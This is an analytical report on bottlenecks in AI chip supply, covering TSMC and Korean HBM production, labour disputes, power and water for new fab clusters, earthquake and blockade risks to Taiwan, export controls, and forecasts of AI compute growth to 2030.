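There is no public case of a staff shortage delaying a fab in Taiwan. TSMC says its newest node, N2, entered volume production on schedule in 2025. Engineers had to master a new type of transistor to start production, so a serious shortage of skilled people would probably have delayed it.

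Even so, AsiaOne reported that Wei said "what we still lack most is talent" in the June 2026 speech in which he recalled worrying about water. With President Lai present, he asked for help training workers and keeping them in rural Pingtung, the site of the new science park. Executives often use such occasions to ask the government for support, but Wei also said that he might soon stop worrying about land, water and electricity, so he seems to think that staff are the more lasting problem.

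The number of people TSMC has to hire each year is

hires = staff × (growth rate + turnover)

TSMC has about 80,000 employees in Taiwan. If that number grows by 8% a year and 3% of employees leave each year, TSMC needs about 8,800 recruits in 2026, equal to 13% of Taiwan's new science and engineering graduates. In 2035 it would need about 17,700, or 26%. If the number of graduates also fell by a fifth, the share would be 33%. These shares overstate TSMC's demand for new graduates, because some recruits are experienced or have no degree. About two-thirds of the increase from 13% to 33% would come from TSMC's growth and a third from the smaller number of graduates.

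Taiwan's chip industry association has forecast a severe shortage of engineers by the mid-2030s, even if every graduate in electrical and information engineering joined the industry. The association has an interest in warning of a shortage, but the timing is plausible. TSMC would probably still fill most of its jobs by raising pay, while smaller chipmakers and suppliers would cut back first. TSMC could also build more of its fabs abroad. The number of young engineers will fall most steeply in the 2040s, and by then AI may have changed the work so much that today's staffing levels are a poor guide to how many engineers a fab will need.

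## South Korea's memory makers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component in AI accelerators, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supplied 83% of it in the second quarter of 2026. Strikes have reduced the two companies' output very little so far. Electricity and water are harder problems, because the cluster they are building in Yongin, south of Seoul, could use a fifth as much power as South Korea now generates.

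### Where the memory comes from

SK Hynix has three DRAM fabs in Icheon, south-east of Seoul. In early 2026 it also began making DRAM for HBM at M15X, a new fab in Cheongju, further south. The company has packaging plants in both cities, according to its US share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). Samsung makes its HBM chips in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, according to Gadget Hacks. SK Hynix also depends on Taiwan for HBM4, its newest memory, because TSMC makes the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack.

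Stacking sets HBM apart from ordinary DRAM. To connect the chips vertically, the manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each memory chip and fills them with metal. A stack has 12 or more chips, each thinner than a human hair, and their filled holes have to line up. SK Hynix injects a liquid between the chips and hardens it, which removes heat better than laying a film between them. Such thin chips bend when heated, and a gap in the filling can trap heat or break a connection. Engineers have to find a combination of temperature, pressure and materials that prevents both bending and gaps.

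One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each added chip leaves the stack working with probability *y*, the yield of a stack of *n* chips is

stack yield = *y*^*n*

If the yield is 98% per layer, 78% of 12-chip stacks work. Raising the yield to 99% increases that share to 89%, which gives 13% more memory from the same cleanroom. For 16-chip stacks, the gain is 18%. These percentages are illustrative because the companies don't publish their yields.

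Samsung's recent history suggests that money and machines are not enough to make advanced memory. Samsung is one of the world's largest memory makers, yet it struggled for much of 2025 to make HBM3E chips that met Nvidia's standards, as Fortune (2026) reported. The design of the memory chips may have been as much the cause as the stacking. Samsung later caught up. It began mass-producing HBM4 in February 2026 and by May had sold all it could make that year.

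### Engineers who change sides

Engineers who have solved these problems are valuable to rivals. SK Hynix warns investors that competitors try to hire its engineers, which makes trade secrets harder to protect. In early 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix HBM researcher from working for Micron and set a fine of 10 million won for each day he disobeyed. By then, most of his two-year non-compete period had passed.

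Some employees' moves to China have led to criminal cases. In 2025 a court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. That December, prosecutors charged ten people in a related case and alleged that one former Samsung researcher had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand.

There are no public figures for how many HBM engineers have changed employers, and court cases reveal only the moves that someone challenged. A move from SK Hynix to Samsung or Micron doesn't necessarily reduce the world's supply of AI chips, and may even increase it if the engineer helps a company with poor yields. A move to CXMT could also add to supply, but mainly for Chinese accelerators.

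### Bonuses and strikes

Samsung's first strike was a one-day walkout on 7 June 2024, between a public holiday and a weekend. Samsung told Fortune (2024) that production was unaffected and that fewer people were off work than on the comparable day a year earlier. The union called a longer strike in July and said about 6,500 workers joined at first. It lasted around 25 days, according to The Next Web, and Samsung again reported no disruption.

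The 2026 dispute was about how to share the profits of the AI boom. SK Hynix had agreed in September 2025 to remove its cap on bonuses, as DW reported, and to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool, according to Longport. Its operating profit for 2025 was about 47 trillion won, so the pool would come to roughly 140 million won ($90,000) for each of its about 34,000 employees. Samsung's union wanted 15% of operating profit and no cap.

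On 23 April 2026 Samsung workers rallied at Pyeongtaek, and many skipped the night shift. The union said output during the shift fell by 58% in the foundry business and 18% in memory (Farooqui, 2026). These seem to be the only published figures for output lost in either year, and the union had a reason to exaggerate. Even if they are right, Samsung lost about an hour and a half of memory production.

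The union then threatened to strike for 18 days, from 21 May to 7 June. Braun's *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* reported that up to 40,000 workers might take part, while The Next Web expected more than 50,000. The union said a halt in production could cost Samsung over 1 trillion won a day. JPMorgan estimated that the whole strike would cost just over 4 trillion won in lost revenue. Per day, that is less than a quarter of the union's figure, apparently because JPMorgan expected output to fall rather than stop.

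The effect on AI would probably have been small. Samsung had a third of the HBM market, so stopping all its HBM production for 18 days would have cut the world's annual supply by 1.6%, plus any wafers spoiled by the stoppage. If output had instead fallen by 18%, as the union claimed happened in April, the loss would have been 0.3%.

Samsung and the union averted the strike by reaching a deal on 20 May, and 80% of those voting approved it, as union leader Choi Seung-ho told parliament in October. 권 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*, reports that memory staff received a special bonus tied to the company's results. Staff who make phones, televisions and appliances got 6 million won each.

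Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) put the largest chip bonuses at up to 100 times what smartphone staff received. If the comparison is with a bonus of 6 million won, the largest chip bonuses were about 600 million won, or nearly $400,000. About 18,000 members left the Samsung union, which lost its majority status in June.

Samsung could face another strike threat in 2027. A union on the consumer side has demanded extra pay worth 1,000 Samsung shares per employee, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026). But a strike by workers who make televisions would hardly affect HBM. The labour ministry has also issued guidance that unions can't lawfully strike over bonuses set as a share of profit. Choi disputes that such bonuses are off limits in negotiations.

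Samsung can afford to settle with its union. JPMorgan estimated that meeting all the union's demands would have reduced Samsung's 2026 operating profit by 7–12%. That is a large sum, but it would not have forced Samsung to make fewer of its sold-out products.

### Fifteen gigawatts in Yongin

Yongin will have two neighbouring chip complexes, one for each company. A third cluster is planned in Honam, the south-western region around Gwangju. *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료* (황, 2026) gives the expected electricity demand and how much KEPCO, the state-owned grid company, has agreed to supply.

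| Complex | Planned fabs | Demand | Agreed supply, October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin | 4 | 6 GW | 6 GW | 황 |
| Samsung, Yongin | 6 | 9 GW | 6 GW, with the rest due in 2027 | 황 |
| Both companies, Honam | 4 | 6.3 GW | 3 GW, with 3 GW more due by the end of 2026 | 황 |

KEPCO has therefore agreed to supply 80% of the electricity Yongin needs, but 황 notes that the lines and substations to deliver it still need permits and construction.

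Each Yongin fab accounts for about 1.5 GW, roughly 13 times the average load of an Arizona fab making 30,000 wafers a month. The Yongin fabs are much larger. *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) describes three stacked production floors. Grid companies also plan for a site's peak demand, which is higher than its average.

If Yongin used 15 GW all year, it would consume 131 billion kWh, or 22% of what South Korea generated in 2025. Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the university KAIST, put the figure at 58% for Yongin, Honam and planned AI data centres together. He gave this estimate at a debate organised by an opposition lawmaker, as reported in *"반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급"* (박, 2026). Both figures assume that every site draws its full demand around the clock, and data centres account for nearly half of the 58%. Jeong's point about timing is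 stronger. A reactor started now would be ready in 2032–2035 at the earliest, and gas turbines are scarce.

Transmission lines can take even longer to build than power stations. KEPCO planned to open a 345-kilovolt line between Dangjin and Asan, on the west coast, in 2012 but finished it only in April 2025, after years of local opposition. Many people in the south-west and along the routes north also object to living beside pylons that carry power to factories near Seoul.

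Money can settle some of these disputes. Residents of Anseong held up a power line to Samsung's Pyeongtaek fabs for about five years, until Samsung agreed in 2019 to pay roughly 48 billion won, a tiny fraction of the cost of a fab, to put part of it in a tunnel. Burying all the lines that Yongin needs would cost far more and take longer.

### Water, and three lost years

The government says Yongin will need 1.5 million tonnes of water a day, more than four times what TSMC used worldwide in 2024. The first pipeline will bring SK Hynix 265,000 tonnes a day. A larger project will supply both complexes with treated wastewater and water from dams and rivers. Its design did not begin until about two years after the government announced the larger cluster in 2023, according to *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* (김, 2026).

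Water has already delayed construction. SK Hynix announced its Yongin complex in 2019 and planned to start building fabs there in 2022. But the city of Yeoju, where the water pipeline starts, withheld a permit for more than a year and didn't relent until November 2022. SK Hynix started building the first fab in February 2025.

The water dispute probably explains only part of those three years. SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in the memory slump of 2023 and spent 8.3 trillion won on plant and equipment, compared with 27.5 trillion won in 2025. It might have left the site empty for a while even with water and permits. But if the site had been ready in 2023, SK Hynix could have started building as soon as demand for HBM took off, and the fab might have opened before the shortage of 2025 and 2026.

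### The case for the south-west

On 29 June 2026 the government announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would each build two memory fabs at the site of Gwangju's military airport, at a total cost of about 800 trillion won. The main argument for the site is electricity. The surrounding Honam region has a large nuclear plant and a lot of solar power, which the fabs could use without anyone having to build long new lines to Seoul. KEPCO plans to supply the first 3 GW from 2029 by branching off an existing line.

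Critics doubt that local power will be enough. Nam (2026) points out in *Reliance on nuclear power clouds southwestern chip cluster plan* that the fabs would rely heavily on nuclear power because solar panels produce nothing at night. The government rejected these doubts within days of the announcement (The Korea Times, *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan*, 2026).

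Water may be just as difficult to supply. The fabs would need 650,000 tonnes a day, including 300,000 from the Dongbok dam, a main source of Gwangju's drinking water. The dam's reservoir fell below 20% of capacity during a drought in spring 2023. The government plans to enlarge dams and reallocate water, but 김 reported in July that it had not published detailed construction plans.

Many engineers also want to stay near Seoul. Koreans talk of a "southern limit line" beyond which graduates won't take jobs, and some put it at Pyeongtaek. Samsung's union has objected to the project, with 80% opposed (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project*). Lee Jong-ho of Seoul National University suggested that Gwangju focus instead on packaging and optical chips, which would build on its existing industry. An industry ministry official replied that Yongin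 alone would not provide enough memory capacity.

### What sets the opening dates

The first phase of SK Hynix's first Yongin fab was 86% complete in early November, according to 이 (2026), *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. Samsung has moved the opening of its first Yongin fab forward by one to two years, to 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026).

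| Facility | Milestone | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | First wafers started | First quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix |
| SK Hynix Yongin fab 1, phase 1 | Cleanroom opens | February 2027 | 이 |
| SK Hynix Yongin fab 1, phase 1 | First production wafers | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 이 |
| P&T7 packaging plant, Cheongju | Construction complete | End of 2027 | SK Hynix |
| SK Hynix Yongin fab 1, phase 2 | Construction complete | June 2028 | 이 |
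| Packaging plant, Indiana | Opens | Second half of 2028 | SK Hynix |
| Samsung Yongin fab 1 | Opens | 2029 | The Korea Times |
| Honam fabs | Built | By 2031 (government target) | 김 |

Until about 2028, cleanrooms and their machines limit how fast South Korea's memory makers can increase supply. At Yongin, the first wastewater plant and underground reservoir were more than 99% complete in November, ahead of the fab. SK Hynix also has supply agreements for all its electricity there. After the cleanroom opens, SK Hynix will need another eight to ten months to install machines and produce wafers. Machines can take over a year to arrive when demand is high.

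SK Hynix could choose to expand more slowly. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that it would put up buildings early but open cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand required, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. That protects the company from another slump like the one in 2023 and lets it expand faster if customers want more.

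From about 2029, fab opening dates are more likely to depend on power lines and water. The government wants to open new fabs at least two years early by speeding up permits and infrastructure (Wang, 2026, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*). Samsung Group has been recruiting energy officials for its think tank (Wang, 2026, *Samsung bolsters energy team as chip projects test power supply*). Both efforts suggest that cleanrooms are not the only obstacle.

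Even if they open on schedule, the new fabs will add capacity fairly slowly. SK Hynix plans to nearly double its DRAM wafer capacity by 2030–2031, according to Wang (2026) in *SK Hynix's US$29 billion Nasdaq plan puts capacity expansion in focus*. That is growth of roughly 15–19% a year, whereas spending on HBM almost doubled between 2024 and 2025. Denser chips and better yields will provide some extra growth, and SK Hynix can switch more of its ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. But the company warned in June that faster construction would not be enough to meet AI demand.

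Staff shortages have not visibly delayed any of these fabs. A strike by concrete truck drivers disrupted Samsung's and SK Hynix's building sites in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*), but SK Hynix still expects to open the Yongin cleanroom in February. A lack of engineers could matter most in Honam, because Samsung and SK Hynix would have to persuade thousands of people to move there while also hiring for Yongin.

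## Earthquakes and a possible blockade of Taiwan

Earthquakes interrupted TSMC's production in Taiwan three times between April 2024 and December 2025, for a few days at most. A Chinese blockade is much less likely in any given year, but it could stop every fab on the island for months. It would also cut off the fuel, parts and people that TSMC would need to restart them.

### Four earthquakes

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. It was the strongest in 25 years and killed 17 people, according to Evertiq's *Earthquake could have cost TSMC $92.44m*. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs and halted work there. TrendForce reported that more than 70% of its machines were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. TSMC had to scrap some wafers, but its fabs never lost power and the EUV machines were undamaged.

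An anonymous source told DIGITIMES that beams and columns had broken at TSMC's N3 fab in Tainan. TSMC later said that none of its fabs had structural damage. TSMC's account is more believable, because a building with broken columns is unlikely to have reopened within three days.

A magnitude 6.4 quake hit Chiayi, just north of Tainan, on 21 January 2025. It may have affected up to 20,000 of TSMC's unfinished wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. TSMC sells at least 12 million wafers a year, so that is no more than about 15 hours of production.

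The Chiayi quake in January 2025 released only about a sixteenth as much energy as the 2024 quake, yet TSMC put its losses from that month's quakes at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, compared with about NT$3 billion in 2024. Magnitude measures the energy released at the source, but damage depends on how hard the ground shakes under the fab. Taiwan and Japan grade this shaking, called intensity, from 0 to 7. In January 2025 it reached 5 at the Tainan science park, where TSMC makes some of its most expensive wafers. The two losses totaled about $250 million, or 0.1% of TSMC's combined revenue for 2024 and 2025.

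The magnitude 7.0 quake of 27 December 2025, off Taiwan's north-east coast, did less damage because it was deeper. TSMC evacuated a few fabs in Hsinchu, and suppliers expected output to be nearly normal two days later, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025). The advanced fabs in the south kept running.

On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake only 10 km deep shook TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, at the upper end of intensity 5 (Chen (2026), *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*). The fab took a week to return to normal (Focus Taiwan (2026), *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*). An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* estimated that a week's halt would cost only $14 million, because the fab makes about 20,000 wafers a month on old nodes. At $20,000 a wafer, the same halt at an N3 fab of that size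 would cost about $90 million.

### What a closer quake could do

When an earthquake hits a fab, quartz parts are often the first to break. A furnace holds a stack of wafers in a quartz rack inside a quartz tube, and one cracked tube can ruin the whole batch. Lithography machines have to place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below, so engineers must check and realign them after an earthquake even when nothing is broken.

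TSMC bolts its machines down, puts some on mounts that absorb shaking and builds both measures into new fabs. This may be why newer fabs such as Fab 18 in Tainan recovered faster than the company's average after the 2024 earthquake. Hutcheson, in *Taiwan's Earthquake*, credits decades of preparation for the small losses. Distance also helped, because the earthquake struck near Hualien, about 100 km or more from TSMC's main sites and across a mountain range.

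A strong, shallow quake under Hsinchu or Tainan would be much worse. Taiwan's deadliest recorded quake, in 1935, had a magnitude of about 7.1 and struck between Hsinchu and Taichung. In September 1999, a larger quake in central Taiwan cut power to Hsinchu's fabs for days. Sony's image sensor plant in Kumamoto, in the same town as TSMC's fab, took about three and a half months to return to full production after the April 2016 quakes.

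If a quake stopped N3 production in Tainan for three months, TSMC would lose up to 500,000 wafers at its mid-2026 rate of output, about a quarter of a year's supply. If the quake also ruined every unfinished wafer, the first new ones would be finished three months after the restart, and the loss would double. That assumption is very pessimistic, since many wafers would survive in their carriers. But even the smaller loss would hurt AI far more than any drought or blackout has so far.

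### War games of a blockade

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. It could invade or try to stop ships and aircraft from reaching the island. A blockade is an act of war under international law, so China might call it a quarantine or a customs inspection.

Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, describes 26 war games that the think tank CSIS ran on a blockade of Taiwan in 2028. In 21 of them, the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's options ranged from boarding merchant ships with its coastguard to bombing Taiwan and US bases. In the other five, the players decided how far to escalate, and two of those games ended in a general war. In each turn, which covered a week, the players sent ships, and models calculated how many got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate.

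In every blockade scenario in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. If nothing got through, electricity would fall to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services.

In war games where the United States stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan. American escorts usually kept the island supplied, but with heavy losses. In one game, Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships, and electricity fell to 35% of normal before recovering. The fabs would probably have closed during the worst weeks, even though the convoys succeeded in the end.

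The estimates of ship losses depend on guesses about how well weapons and crews would perform. The fuel estimates are more reliable because they depend mainly on how much fuel Taiwan stores and burns.

China might not need to stop every ship to disrupt Taiwan's chip production. FDD, a Washington think tank, ran an exercise on how China could restrict Taiwan's energy imports without open war (FDD 2025). According to Fox News, its researchers warned that a blockade or "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's electricity generation within weeks, forcing a choice between supplying hospitals and supplying chipmakers.

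### How the shortages would combine

In the droughts and the gas crisis, Taiwan was short of one input at a time and could use ships, trucks or money to replace it. A blockade would make several inputs scarce at once and cut off the usual ways of replacing them.

Gas generates 48% of Taiwan's electricity, so the island would have about half its normal supply once the gas ran out. If chipmakers still took their usual 17% of the normal total, everyone else would have about 42% of what they normally use. If total supply fell to 20% of normal, running the fabs at full power would leave almost nothing for hospitals and water pumps. All manufacturing would stop at that point, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

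Fabs also import chemicals, helium and spare parts. They keep stocks, but one missing chemical can stop a production line. If an EUV machine broke down, ASML might not be able to send parts or specialists from the Netherlands. Bloomberg Economics (2026) adds that engineers may not want to work in a war. TSMC could not replace them, because most of the people who know its processes live in Taiwan.

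A simple way to estimate a fab's output is to look at its scarcest input:

output = min(power, materials, working machines, staff)

A fab with 90% of its normal staff, 70% of its normal materials and 20% of its normal power can produce at most 20% of its normal output. Restoring full power would raise that limit only to 70%, because materials would still be short. Taiwan would have to fix all three shortages to return to full production.

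During a blockade, flying finished chips out of Taiwan would be easier than bringing fuel in. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a year's N3 output of roughly 2 million wafers weighs 260 tonnes. A C-17 military transport could carry that in about seven flights, or perhaps a few dozen with protective packaging. Generating the electricity for TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would take 3.7 million tonnes of LNG a year, at about 7 kWh per kilogram. That is roughly one tanker a week, which is too much to deliver by air.

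### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics modelled five futures for Taiwan, from war to reconciliation. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes an older, confidential study that the consultancy McKinsey wrote for the US chip industry in 2022.

| Scenario | World GDP | US GDP | China's GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China, first year | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | Bloomberg Economics |
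| Blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | Bloomberg Economics |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips | – | −11% | −16% | Mickle |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. To model a blockade, it assumes that production falls in proportion, by 60% for products such as smartphones and 30% for cars and home electronics, and then adds the effects of tariffs and panic in financial markets. It estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion.

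The biggest uncertainty is how well manufacturers could cope without Taiwanese chips. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. It would cost less if companies could redesign their products around other chips or had large stocks of chips. Bloomberg Economics expects these stocks to run out within weeks, whereas McKinsey thought many large US technology companies could last several months. The one-year blockade is also a simplification, since Bloomberg Economics expects a real one to end much sooner.

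AI companies would lose a larger share of their supply than the model's 62%, because accelerators depend on Taiwan more than other advanced chips do.

No one can put a reliable probability on any of this, but a 1% chance each year of losing a full year of Taiwan's chip output would mean an average loss of 1% of output a year. That is about eight times TSMC's earthquake losses in 2024 and 2025 as a share of its revenue.

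### Whether chips protect Taiwan

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The idea is that the chip industry protects Taiwan because an attack would damage China's economy and because the United States has more reason to defend an island it depends on.

Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* argued that the cost gives every side a strong incentive to avoid a conflict. American chip executives made a similar point to White House officials in 2021, asking why China's leader, Xi Jinping, would harm his own economy. Mickle reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, answered that Russia had shown a country might seize territory even at great economic cost.

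The 2026 model also suggests that chips do less to deter China than the total cost implies. In the war scenario, a lack of chips cuts production in the industries that use them by 30% in China and by 65–75% elsewhere. China makes many older chips itself and would stop exporting them. Much of its 11% loss would come from losing trade with the United States and its allies, which would probably happen even if Taiwan made no chips.

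Taiwan's chip industry might even make an attack more likely. US export controls already stop China from buying the best accelerators, so it has less to lose if TSMC stops making them. If Chinese leaders believed that AI was about to give the United States a decisive military advantage, they might want to shut down TSMC's fabs. Capturing the fabs would be less useful, because they can't run for long without foreign parts and software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's fabs inoperable.

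Chips may matter little in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. Every Chinese leader since Mao has wanted to unify Taiwan with China, a goal that predates TSMC's founding in 1987. Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely trigger for war is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to declare independence. It sees the risk of a failed invasion as a major reason for China's caution. This seems the most convincing explanation, though the economic cost probably adds to that caution.

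The shield may work better on Washington, so some people in Taiwan fear that the United States will care less about the island once it has enough fabs in Arizona. A study described in Asia Society's *New Report* (2023) called America's dependence on Taiwan's chips a serious risk and recommended reducing it while protecting Taiwan's autonomy. The two goals are compatible only if the United States has other reasons to defend Taiwan. American dependence will last for years, since most advanced capacity will still be in Taiwan in 2030.

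### What would be left for AI

Most accelerators already in use would keep working, because they are in data centres outside Taiwan. If 5% failed each year and nobody could replace them, 86% would still work after three years. AI compute would therefore grow more slowly or gradually shrink. Companies would probably keep old chips for longer, and the price of renting them would rise.

Some production would continue in Arizona, where TSMC's first fab is planned to make 30,000 wafers a month. That would be enough for the logic in about 400,000 B200s a month if the fab made nothing else. Turning those wafers into accelerators would be harder, because TSMC does its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan, and switching to Intel's packaging method would take time and new designs. SK Hynix gets the base dies for its HBM4 from TSMC, so memory would be short too.

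Samsung is the most complete alternative to TSMC because it makes advanced logic and HBM and can also package them. But its yields and capacity at the newest nodes have lagged, and a war would disrupt shipping around South Korea. Bloomberg Economics estimates that such a war would cut South Korea's GDP by 23%.

If the blockade ended with the fabs intact, restarting exports could still take months. Replacing destroyed fabs would take years, and the whole industry would be competing for machines. If TSMC lost 150 EUV machines, ASML would need about three years to replace them at its recent rate of about 50 a year, even if it supplied no one else.

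Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says building alternative sources of chips will take decades. That may be true of Taiwan's whole chip industry, but it is probably too pessimistic for AI accelerators. TSMC's first Arizona fab took three and a half years, though it relied on engineers from Taiwan, who might be unable to leave after a war.

### Why concentration helps chip controls

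The concentration of AI chip production makes the supply fragile but also easier to control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and it can enforce the restrictions partly because nearly every such chip depends on TSMC's fabs and ASML's machines. Governments trying to count existing accelerators can start with the records of a few companies.

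*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that relies on this. Inspectors would follow new chips through the supply chain. Chips already installed would be harder to find, so governments would combine sales records, data on electricity use, inspections and intelligence. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs outside monitored sites.

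Knowing who made a chip does not reveal where it went. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei accelerator. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls alone can't verify who uses a chip, detect smuggling through other countries or stop someone from renting the same computing power online.

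Circuits that measure a chip's use could help. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that chipmaking may have become less concentrated by then.

Moving fabs out of Taiwan need not weaken these controls, which work because only a few companies make the chips. TSMC's fabs in Arizona reduce the geographic concentration that makes earthquakes and blockades dangerous, but TSMC still runs them. Chinese fabs that can make advanced accelerators without TSMC are a greater threat to the controls. So is a war over Taiwan, because governments that lost their supply would want their own chip industries.

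## Forecasts of AI compute to 2030

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most forecasters expect fast growth to continue to 2030, though several expect it to slow. AI companies already take more than half of TSMC's N3 wafers, so they can't get many more by outbidding phone makers. Later in the decade, ASML may be unable to build EUV machines fast enough.

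### How fast AI compute is growing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. By the end of 2025 chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

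Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had created. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that sales had doubled every nine months since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also just be a lull between two generations of chip, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July.

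If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total ever sold will soon grow at the same rate, because chips sold in the past year will make up 60% of it. For the same reason, Epoch AI can ignore old chips that companies have switched off.

The totals are rough. Most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two, and chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

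H100-equivalents also leave out improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a lot for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that includes memory and links, while computing power alone grew 2.6 times.

### Four sources of growth

New compute grows when fabs make more wafers, when AI gets a larger share of them and when each wafer provides more computing power. Memory and packaging also have to keep up:

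growth in new compute = min(wafers × AI's share × computing per wafer, memory, packaging)

Each term is a multiple of the previous year's figure, so 1.2 means growth of 20%.

Chiam and colleagues expected AI's share of N3 wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That alone would multiply the supply of new compute by about 1.43 (0.86 ÷ 0.60). If AI then took all the remaining N3 wafers, the supply would grow by a further factor of only 1.16.

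Suppose fabs make 20% more N3 wafers every year, each wafer provides 50% more computing power than the year before, and memory and packaging keep up. Both percentages are guesses.

| Year | Wafers | AI's share | Computing per wafer | Growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.2 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 2.6 times |
| 2028 | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 2.1 times |
| 2029 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.8 times |

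Growth in AI compute slows even though fabs and chips improve as fast as before. AI companies can delay the slowdown by moving to the N2 process, where they can still take wafer supply from phone makers, but they would eventually exhaust that supply too.

Computing power per wafer improves in jumps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips grew 1.6 times and performance per chip about 1.6 times. But chips have become larger. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and has twice as much logic silicon, so at the same yield, a wafer of B200s provides only about 15% more computing power than a wafer of H100s.

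Rubin is a bigger step. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel says it performs about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 1,000–2,000 trillion for Blackwell. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which published Chiam and colleagues' estimates. Rubin and Blackwell both have two large dies. Nvidia has also gained speed by designing chips for shorter numbers, going from 16 bits to 8 and now 4, which leaves little room for further reductions.

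Memory production may not grow as fast as logic chip production. Rubin eases the problem because it is much faster than the B300 but carries no more HBM. However, SK Hynix plans to expand its DRAM wafer capacity by only about 15–19% a year. To supply many more accelerators, memory makers will have to keep switching wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. They can do this only until all their DRAM wafers are used for HBM.

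### Earlier forecasts and what happened

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the compute used to train the largest AI models could not keep growing as it had in the previous decade, partly because AI chips were scarce. It thought the slowdown might already have begun. CSET was partly right, because growth has been slower but still very fast. CSET started from a trend of doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year, while Epoch AI finds growth of about five times a year since 2020.

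In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could grow fourfold each year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow: electricity, chip manufacturing, data and delays inside computer clusters. Electricity was the tightest limit, allowing a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations. Chip manufacturing was next, at about 9 × 10^29.

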